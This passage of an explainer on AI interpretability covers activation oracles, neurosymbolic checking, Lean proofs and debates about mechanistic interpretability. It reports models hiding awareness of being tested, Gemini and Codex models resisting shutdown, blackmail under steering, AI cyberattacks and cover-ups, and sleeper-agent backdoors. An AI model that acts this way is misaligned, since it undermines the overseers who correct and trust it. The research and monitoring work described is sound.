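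Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on audits in which the right answer was known. In one, the subject model had learned to give clues to a secret word without writing it, and the oracle had to name the word. Across the audits, the oracles did at least as well as the best existing methods, including on kinds of input absent from their training data. Oracles are also much quicker to use than an attribution graph.

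Anthropic uses similar tools, and its interpretability team changed its priorities in December 2026 partly because they looked promising. In *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov reports that in about 29% of test sessions, translations of the model's activations indicated that it represented the session as a test but did not write this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes a figure for Mythos 5.2 based on a stricter criterion. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an audit, and a second model scored how strongly the internal evidence tied awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The score was high enough to count in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

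### Checking a translation

An oracle is a language model, so it can make things up. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An answer such as "The model is considering how to respond" would be true of almost any activations. Asking for specific answers makes them easier to check, but they can still be wrong.

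One remedy is to ask an oracle the same question several times and keep only the answers that agree. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites work in which this reduced invented answers. It is probably safer than asking the oracle for its confidence, because language models often give confidence estimates that are too high. An oracle can still make the same mistake every time, so agreement does not prove that an answer is correct.

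A correct answer may also come from the oracle's own reasoning. Suppose researchers give the oracle a subject model's activations for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and ask which state they represent. The oracle might answer "Texas" because the subject model had computed it, but it might also recover "Dallas" from the activations and infer "Texas" itself. Powerful probes have the same weakness. To check for this, researchers can give an ordinary model only the text and ask it the same question. If it does as well as the oracle, the oracle's answer is no evidence of what the subject model computed.

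Researchers can run a stronger check by intervening on the activations, replacing the part that seems to hold "Texas" with the corresponding part from the prompt about Oakland. If the translation was right, the oracle should now answer "California" and the subject model should complete the sentence with "Sacramento". If only the oracle's answer changes, its answer depended on information that the subject model does not use. To test a claim such as "the model believes this is a test", researchers can suppress the corresponding representation and measure whether the model's behavior changes, which would also answer cheema's objection.

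Researchers can also test a description by translating it back into activations. They predict the activations from the description alone, put them back into the subject model and measure how much worse it performs. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of single neurons this way. A vague description would fail because it fits too many different activations. The test is still inconclusive for longer texts, since a description could get most of the activations right and be wrong about the one detail that matters.

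These checks apply to what an oracle reports, and omissions are harder to detect. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes between what the activations represent and what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts after further training. If such an oracle does not mention deception, that is poor evidence that the subject model isn't deceiving anyone. Before treating an omission as evidence that a concept is absent, researchers would have to show that the oracle reliably reports the concept when they know it is present.

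## Can the reasoning be moved into code, logic or proofs?

Researchers who read a network's activations, or another model's translation of them, can still be wrong about what the network did. Another approach is to give the network less of the reasoning to do. In a *neurosymbolic system*, the network proposes something explicit, such as a fact, a program or a proof, and an ordinary program executes or checks it. People can read the explicit part as they read MYCIN's rules, but they don't have to write all of it by hand.

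### Adding two handwritten digits

MYCIN needed a physician to look at a stained specimen and type in the result. DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, puts a neural network in the physician's place. It is one of the designs that Belle and Marcus describe, and it feeds a network's outputs into a logic program that can handle probabilities. In the standard example, the system sees pictures of two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The rule for adding them takes one line:

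```
addition(A, B, Sum) :- digit(A, X), digit(B, Y), Sum is X + Y.
```

Pictures A and B add up to Sum if A shows the digit X, B shows the digit Y, and Sum is X + Y. The network supplies the `digit` facts, each with a probability. Suppose it gives the first picture a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being a 2, and the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and a 20% chance of being a 6. The program multiplies the probabilities for each pair:

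| | Second picture is 5 (0.8) | Second picture is 6 (0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First picture is 3 (0.9) | Sum 8: 0.72 | Sum 9: 0.18 |
| First picture is 2 (0.1) | Sum 7: 0.08 | Sum 8: 0.02 |

Two pairs give 8, so the probability of 8 is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A reader can see both pairs and how much probability each contributed.

The rule also helps to train the network. The training examples contain only pairs of pictures and their sums, with no labels for single digits. If the correct sum is 8, a small increase in the probability that the first picture is a 3 raises the probability of 8 by 0.8 times as much, because the second picture has a 0.8 probability of being a 5. The same increase for a 2 raises it by only 0.2 times as much, because the second picture has a 0.2 probability of being a 6. Training therefore pushes the network mainly toward reading the first picture as a 3.

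The trace is exact from the digits onward, but the network may misread the digits and still get the sums right. Suppose every training pair consisted of a 2 with either a 3 or a 4. A network could read each 2 as a 1, each 3 as a 4 and each 4 as a 5, and still add every pair correctly. Given a 3 and a 4, it would then answer 9 instead of 7. Training on pairs of identical digits would prevent this, because two 2s must add up to 4. Belle and Marcus cite evidence that networks in such systems can learn properties other than the intended ones.

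Some researchers instead put the rule into the training loss, so that the loss rises when the network's output breaks the rule. The trained network then runs without the rule, and Belle and Marcus warn that its outputs may still break it. DeepProbLog, by contrast, applies its rule to every answer.

### Questions answered by running code

A language model can write the program as well as supply the facts. Suppose a clinic receives 14 boxes of 24 vials, nine of the vials are broken, and three wards share the rest equally. Instead of stating how many each ward gets, the model writes:

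```
vials = 14 * 24
usable = vials - 9
print(usable / 3)
```

Python runs the code and prints 109.0. Logic-LM, a system from 2023, handles logic puzzles similarly. A language model translates the question into logical formulas, and a solver computes the answer. Belle and Marcus also mention an early ChatGPT extension that sent questions such as the distance from Chicago to Tokyo to the calculation service Wolfram Alpha.

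Unlike a chain of thought, the code completely determines the answer. If someone changes the 9 to 10, the result changes accordingly. But nothing checks the translation from English. If the clinic meant nine broken vials per box, Python would still run the wrong program. A reader could find that mistake in the second line if the model put its reasoning into the code. But the model could also work out the answer internally and write `print(109)`, a program that is still faithful but contains no reasoning.

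Belle and Marcus leave open whether a language model with a Python interpreter is neurosymbolic in the same sense as one with a logic solver. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, counts tool use as neurosymbolic only if the model produces something like a program, a query or a proof, which explicit operations then execute or check. A model that looks up a document or reasons in English is not neurosymbolic by that definition.

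### Are these systems easier to understand?

Advocates often present interpretability as a main benefit of neurosymbolic systems. Michel--Delétie and Sarker, in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, searched more than 10,000 papers from leading conferences in 2021 and 2022 for neurosymbolic work on interpretability, safety, fairness or privacy. All but two of the papers they selected were about interpretability. However, they note that researchers generally assess the interpretability of their own systems. They also cite studies of AI explanations in general. In one, explanations helped novices using an AI system but did not necessarily help experts. In another, explanations made people's decisions quicker but less accurate.

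The review assumes that symbolic systems are transparent, although XCON may not have been transparent to the people who maintained it. Mättas and colleagues are more careful. They coded 152 papers from 2020 to mid-2026 and recorded whether each benefit had been measured, proved, only claimed, or not evaluated. They list recurring drawbacks, including added overhead, guarantees of limited scope, and the risk that the program or formula is itself invalid. Stan and colleagues had found that few studies tested explanations on people. The reviews therefore give good evidence that these systems contain parts a person could read, but much weaker evidence that people understand the systems better as a result.

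### How a computer checks a proof

In mathematics, an explicit program can check every step of the work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, is the system most mathematicians use for this. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

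```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The top line states that, for any propositions P and Q, if `h` is a proof of "P and Q", then "Q and P" follows. The line below it is the proof, which requires a proof of Q and then a proof of P. `h.right` takes the proof of Q out of `h`, and `h.left` takes out the proof of P. If they were in the opposite order, Lean would report an error, because `h.left` proves P where the statement requires Q. Fodor and Pylyshyn's symbolic machine used the same rule as `h.left` when it inferred P from "P & Q".

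A small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks every proof, whether a person or a program wrote it. The kernel rejects wrong proofs, so a language model can suggest many of them without making the final result less reliable. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, combines a language model with a search through Lean proofs in this way.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from Lean's axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists the ones a proof uses. `swap` uses none, and ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard ones.

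### The statement may not be what someone meant

The kernel cannot check that the statement is what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone might write it like this:

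```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false because ℕ includes zero in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the line also required x to be less than zero, no number in ℕ would qualify, so the statement would be true for that reason alone and Lean would accept a very short proof.

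An expert can check one line by eye, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. According to Buzzard, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. The code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code by Buzzard's count. In about 38 of those 290, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

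The same thing happened on a small scale at the website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, which checked the 26 Lean files it had published. Six different kernels accepted all of them, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

### Proofs of millions of lines

People used to translate proofs into this form by hand. In 2026 language models made the work far faster.

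| Theorem | Who wrote the formal proof | Lines | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kepler conjecture | People | about 500,000 | about 20 work-years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | 13 million | 11 days |
| Classification of finite simple groups | AI agents directed by Axiom Math's staff | 43.1 million | 24 days |

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof, which specialists have relied on for decades, fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the translation into Lean, a checker that rejects any unjustified step, exposed many problems in these publications. Most were small, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a published argument for the Unbalanced Group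 Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the new proof reaches this theorem by a different route.

The proofs are also compositional. Using a theorem in Lean requires only its statement, not its proof, so the theorem plays the same role wherever it is used. Anthropic found this essential for Fermat's Last Theorem. Its first attempts failed because the dozens of Claude agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that keeps statements and proofs in separate files. It also records which results depend on which (DAPLab, *Prove2Me*, 2026). The final proof combines about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

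Other projects can reuse such theorems. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of 16 million lines, based on a standard reference work in algebraic geometry, from which people and AI agents can import results. Code that nobody has tidied is harder to reuse. Anthropic says in its walk-through of the Fermat proof that the proof is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Formal proofs also need some upkeep, though much less than XCON's rules did. A new release of Lean broke two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files.

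### Checking the checker

A proof checker is itself a program and can contain bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. It also passed an independent checker called nanoda. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the version of nanoda used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developers had since fixed.

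de Moura concluded that independent checkers are still useful, since the false proof had needed two separate bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was less impressed. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared storing whole proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that also turns out not to work.

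A better remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. This is *formal verification*, which means stating what a program must do and proving that it does so for every possible input. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its own steps as it ran, but he found it too slow (*Riemann con leche*, Breitner 2026). His next checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers every run. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under his close supervision.

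According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof shows that con-leche accepts only mathematics that set theory can represent, so it can never accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. The software that turns con-leche into machine code could still have a bug, so Breitner also had AI translate the checker into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two kernels are also not fully independent, because the official one checked the proof about con-leche.

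Companies also verify more ordinary software. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* mentions that Amazon runs automatic solvers a billion times a day as part of the security controls for its online storage. These solvers handle only questions in a simple logical language, but nobody has to write a proof. Proof assistants can handle much more, but using them took so much labor that few companies could justify it. If AI does the labor, the hard part is stating the right property to prove. For instance, a correct specification of sorting must require that the output be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. If it required only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

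### Checked but not understood

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had made it with Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The communities made four checks, which match four questions that Buzzard had recommended asking about any such proof:

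1. The statement is the one in Mathlib, which experts had already examined carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is identical to Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, including con-leche and its Rust translation, accepted the proof.

None of this required trusting Claude or Alpöge. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof in case the original code contained something malicious. Buzzard had used a sandbox for the same reason when he first tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof.

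The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true but don't explain why. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version of the proof would fill about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge expects most of it to prove unnecessary. Written papers can also be unclear. OpenAI published one with its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and found much of the paper unclear.

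In the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), mathematicians object that AI companies value a proof's validity above understanding and accountability. The certification answers doubts about validity, but not the concerns about understanding and accountability. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving a result first and more for digesting it, which includes finding the right proof to replace the first one.

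A Lean proof is still much more readable than a log of a transformer's activations. Anyone can open it at any theorem, look up each symbol, and find out exactly what the theorem means and which earlier results it uses. But someone who reads the proof line by line has the same problem as Clancey's medical students, because each step follows from the rules but nothing explains the plan behind the steps.

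The proof also does not record how Claude found it. Anthropic published excerpts of Claude's thinking while it worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, but these are chains of thought and have the same limitations as any others. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true does not need such a record, because the kernel would accept the same proof however it was found. But the record matters a great deal for understanding what the model is aiming at, or how it will approach a different task.

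Checking a model's output can still protect people who do not understand the model. The models in *Sleeper Agents* inserted vulnerabilities into code only in response to certain prompts. A checker that required a proof that the code had no vulnerability of that kind would have rejected the bad code, even if nobody had known about the hidden behavior. This protection covers only properties that someone thought to specify, and only outputs that go through the checker.

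### What nobody can specify

Many tasks have no specification precise enough for a proof. Engineers could prove that a car's controller brakes whenever its camera system reports a pedestrian. But to prove that the camera system reports every pedestrian, they would first need a formal definition of which arrays of pixels show one. Similarly, DeepProbLog has an exact rule for addition but no rule that defines a handwritten 3.

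Judgement is even harder to formalize. A program can check that a summary has no more than 200 words, but nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary. People can often recognize one, so they can still assess such work case by case. They can also train another network to imitate their assessments, but that network would be as hard to inspect as the one it was checking.

Goals are the hardest to specify. Belle and Marcus argue that neurosymbolic methods are probably necessary for further progress but are not sufficient, and that formal approaches may miss harms nobody can quantify. A hospital could formalize rules such as a maximum dose and have a checker enforce them on every prescription, but it could not do the same with "act in the patient's interest". The people who certified the Riemann proof could compare its statement with one that mathematicians had already agreed on, whereas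 doctors, patients and families often disagree about what a patient's interest is. A formal version would have to settle that disagreement before any checker could use it.

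## Should researchers still aim for a complete account of a network?

Many researchers took up mechanistic interpretability hoping to read a whole network as a programmer reads source code. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this would require a description of the computation that holds in every context. Nobody has such a description of a language model, and the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer make one their main goal. Some researchers think a complete description was never achievable, while others think it has recently become easier to achieve.

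### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse engineer networks completely. Work toward that goal, including their own, had progressed less than they had hoped. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things that matter for safety, such as recognizing when they were being tested and behaving better during tests. Researchers could now study such behavior directly instead of preparing for it in theory.

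The team lists several obstacles to a complete account. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe activations with a dictionary of learned features, leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. A larger dictionary captures concepts that had been part of the error. Networks also compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Models now do much of their work over long stretches of text and calls to other software, so explaining a single pass through the layers explains less of the outcome. Networks designed to be readable still cost too much to build at the size of the leading models.

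The team now measures its progress with *proxy tasks*, which have results that researchers can check today and stand in for problems they expect to face later. In one, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought.

In one investigation, those methods were enough to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Gemini was solving a series of mathematics problems when it received a warning that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the script even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and shut down. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that the shutdown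 took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. The explanation may not cover every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction.

### Testing the tools on practical tasks

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, which it at first judged by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a given number of features. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recalls learning little from the first half of that year, because nobody knew what a better score would make possible.

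The researchers then tried using SAEs for practical tasks, including detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared a simple method, a linear probe on the activations, with a probe that used a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probe to do better on kinds of request absent from its training data, because its features were interpretable. It mostly didn't, and SAEs did worse than the linear probe. SAEs also gave poor results when the team tried to make models forget chosen knowledge. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving SAEs a lower priority.

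A probe that reads only SAE features cannot use anything the SAE failed to reconstruct, which may explain part of the result. The team also notes that Nguyen and colleagues found SAEs better for detecting personal information, though not when they used only English text. SAEs have also helped researchers discover things they were not looking for, such as features that are active only for people or places a model knows facts about. Nanda concludes that SAEs are good for suggesting hypotheses, but that simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

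The team's main example of useful interpretability came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, it measured a misbehavior rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's group suppressed this recognition with a *steering vector*:

**v** = **a**(test) − **a**(user)

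**a**′ = **a** − α**v**

Here **a**(test) is the model's activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test", and **a**(user) is its activations on one such as "you are talking to a real user". The difference, **v**, should represent being tested. The researchers subtract **v**, scaled by α, from the activations **a** while the model runs. The model then misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

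The 8% is hard to interpret. The vector might also contain something related to misbehavior itself, so subtracting it could cause actions the model would never otherwise take. Nanda's team doubts that this happened but says researchers should check for it. They could, for instance, subtract the vector in situations the model already treats as real, where any extra misbehavior couldn't come from suppressing its recognition of a test. The result also depends on which vector is used. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, as it did with other vectors. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the original tests were unreliable than that the true rate is 8%.

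### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's team made a similar change in 2026, largely because the company needed its help sooner. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted. As models do more reasoning without writing it out, people who read only their text may miss more. The team also wants to predict how training will change a model's behavior, because alignment training often generalizes poorly.

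Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, but that translating activations into text looks tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator, the *natural language autoencoder*, built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, so the description has to carry information about the original.

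When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model interpreted a situation as a test without mentioning it. In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the translator outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which words, and that the translator may invent the thoughts people want to monitor. Anthropic already bases some monitors on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

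### Does a short account exist?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers were wrong to expect a simple mechanism. They consider neural networks complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak connections. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. People often cannot say why they chose one parking spot over another, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume AI systems reason in steps a person could follow.

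They also argue from size. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, whereas an explanation that someone can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or roughly a kilobyte, which is about a billionth of the size. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, they argue, someone might be able to build a far smaller model that does the same. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

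Hendrycks and Hiscott cite mixed but discouraging evidence from past research. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, hardly changed when researchers randomized the weights in some of the network's layers. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, that were involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons and use them to detect and change a model's behavior without a full account of its mechanisms.

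The size argument rules out a paragraph-long explanation of a language model, but a complete account could be much longer. People can use a reference work or a library of formal proofs without holding it all in mind, as long as they can find the part they need. A network's size also doesn't show how long its explanation must be. Huang and colleagues reduced two transformers of very different sizes to the same three-line program for finding the most frequent character. However, predicting human writing probably has no solution that short.

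Unusual cases are a problem for Hendrycks and Hiscott's proposal too, since a description of broad patterns can easily leave them out. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team offers a compromise. The team thinks networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behavior, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. If so, a short account could be useful, but a complete one would have to be long.

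### The case for continuing

Partial tools are better at finding a known problem than at showing that no others exist. Lindsey's group could suppress Claude's recognition of tests because they already suspected it, but they learned nothing about problems for which they had no pair of prompts. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. A complete account could in principle rule out hidden aims as well as find them. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of an overview of AI safety research, classifies this work as aimed at the worst case.

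*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes another way to use detailed knowledge of a network. The Alignment Research Center, where Winer works, hopes to detect structure in a network as training adds it. A program would use this structure to estimate how often the network will fail catastrophically on a given range of inputs, and researchers would then train the network to lower the estimate. Tests alone would need millions of trials to show that failures are very rare, whereas this method would not need to observe any failures. If the program can use the structure, people might not have to understand it. But researchers have not yet built the parts of this plan needed for it to work on a powerful AI.

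*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The paper, which Nanda and Lindsey both co-wrote, identifies unsolved problems at every step.

Recent work on neurons has made the first step look easier. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data. In the retrained model, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls it the first non-trivial network "I feel I mostly understand". This is a personal judgment about an image model, but no one has come as close to a complete account of a language model. Shone and Dunlap found that what a neuron in a language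 model adds to the residual stream keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This would make it easier to describe a neuron once instead of separately for every layer that uses its output.

Even if every neuron were labeled, the connections between them could be misleading. Suppose one neuron writes (1, 0) to the stream and a later neuron reads in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The connection between them has a strength of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, even if the neurons are never active on the same text. Turner and colleagues study such *interference weights*, which look like part of the model's program but are irrelevant or harmful to its behavior. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. If researchers could reliably identify and remove these connections, the remaining ones might show the circuits that matter. So far, Turner and colleagues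 have studied the problem in detail only in a one-layer transformer.

AI agents can now do much of the work in the second step, as they did for Tigges and colleagues. Labor was a serious obstacle when each circuit took a person a day or more. Nanda's team counts investigations by agents among the field's successes.

The third step has not become easier to the same extent. Agents could write millions of lines of formal proof because Lean rejected every invalid step, but no comparable tool rejects a wrong description of a neuron. Researchers have to test descriptions by making predictions from them and intervening on the network, and several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. More labor may therefore produce more explanations without showing which are right.

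Some critics also object to judging interpretability by its practical results. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods aimed at understanding need more resources but have to compete with less demanding ones on the same tasks, so researchers drop them before they produce any understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It recommends setting a time limit on such work, often two weeks, and then looking for a prediction that can test the idea. Lindsey also uses measurable tasks as a final check, but finds them less helpful during the research.

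### What the sides disagree about

Researchers disagree about whether a useful account has to be short. Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that nobody will explain a language model in a paragraph. Cammarata's results suggest that the parts may still be readable, and AI agents could help people search a very long account. But readable parts do not by themselves explain a decision that involves thousands of them.

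Another question is how much understanding safety requires. Researchers may need to understand only the mechanism involved to explain one incident or repair one fault. To show that a model has no hidden aim, they would need to understand much more of it, though perhaps not every fact it stores. Nanda's team thinks better monitoring and investigation can reduce the risk even without ruling out hidden aims. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Someone who believes that a single missed case could be disastrous has more reason to keep looking for such a path.

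Whether to aim for a complete account also depends on how much time researchers have. In December 2025, the DeepMind team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years and took seriously the possibility that human-level general AI would arrive in two to five. Anthropic's horizon of 6 to 18 months is much shorter. Faster AI progress gives researchers more capable agents to help them, but it also makes a model more likely to be obsolete before they finish explaining it. A complete account would be more valuable if much of it carried over to the next model.

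In practice, the sides mostly disagree about how to divide the work. Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse engineering. Nanda's team wants that work to continue as one approach among several, judged by practical results instead of by how accurately it reconstructs activations. A fair test would be to plant a hidden aim in a model and see whether agents working from its neurons and connections can find the aim when probes, steering and written reasoning all fail.
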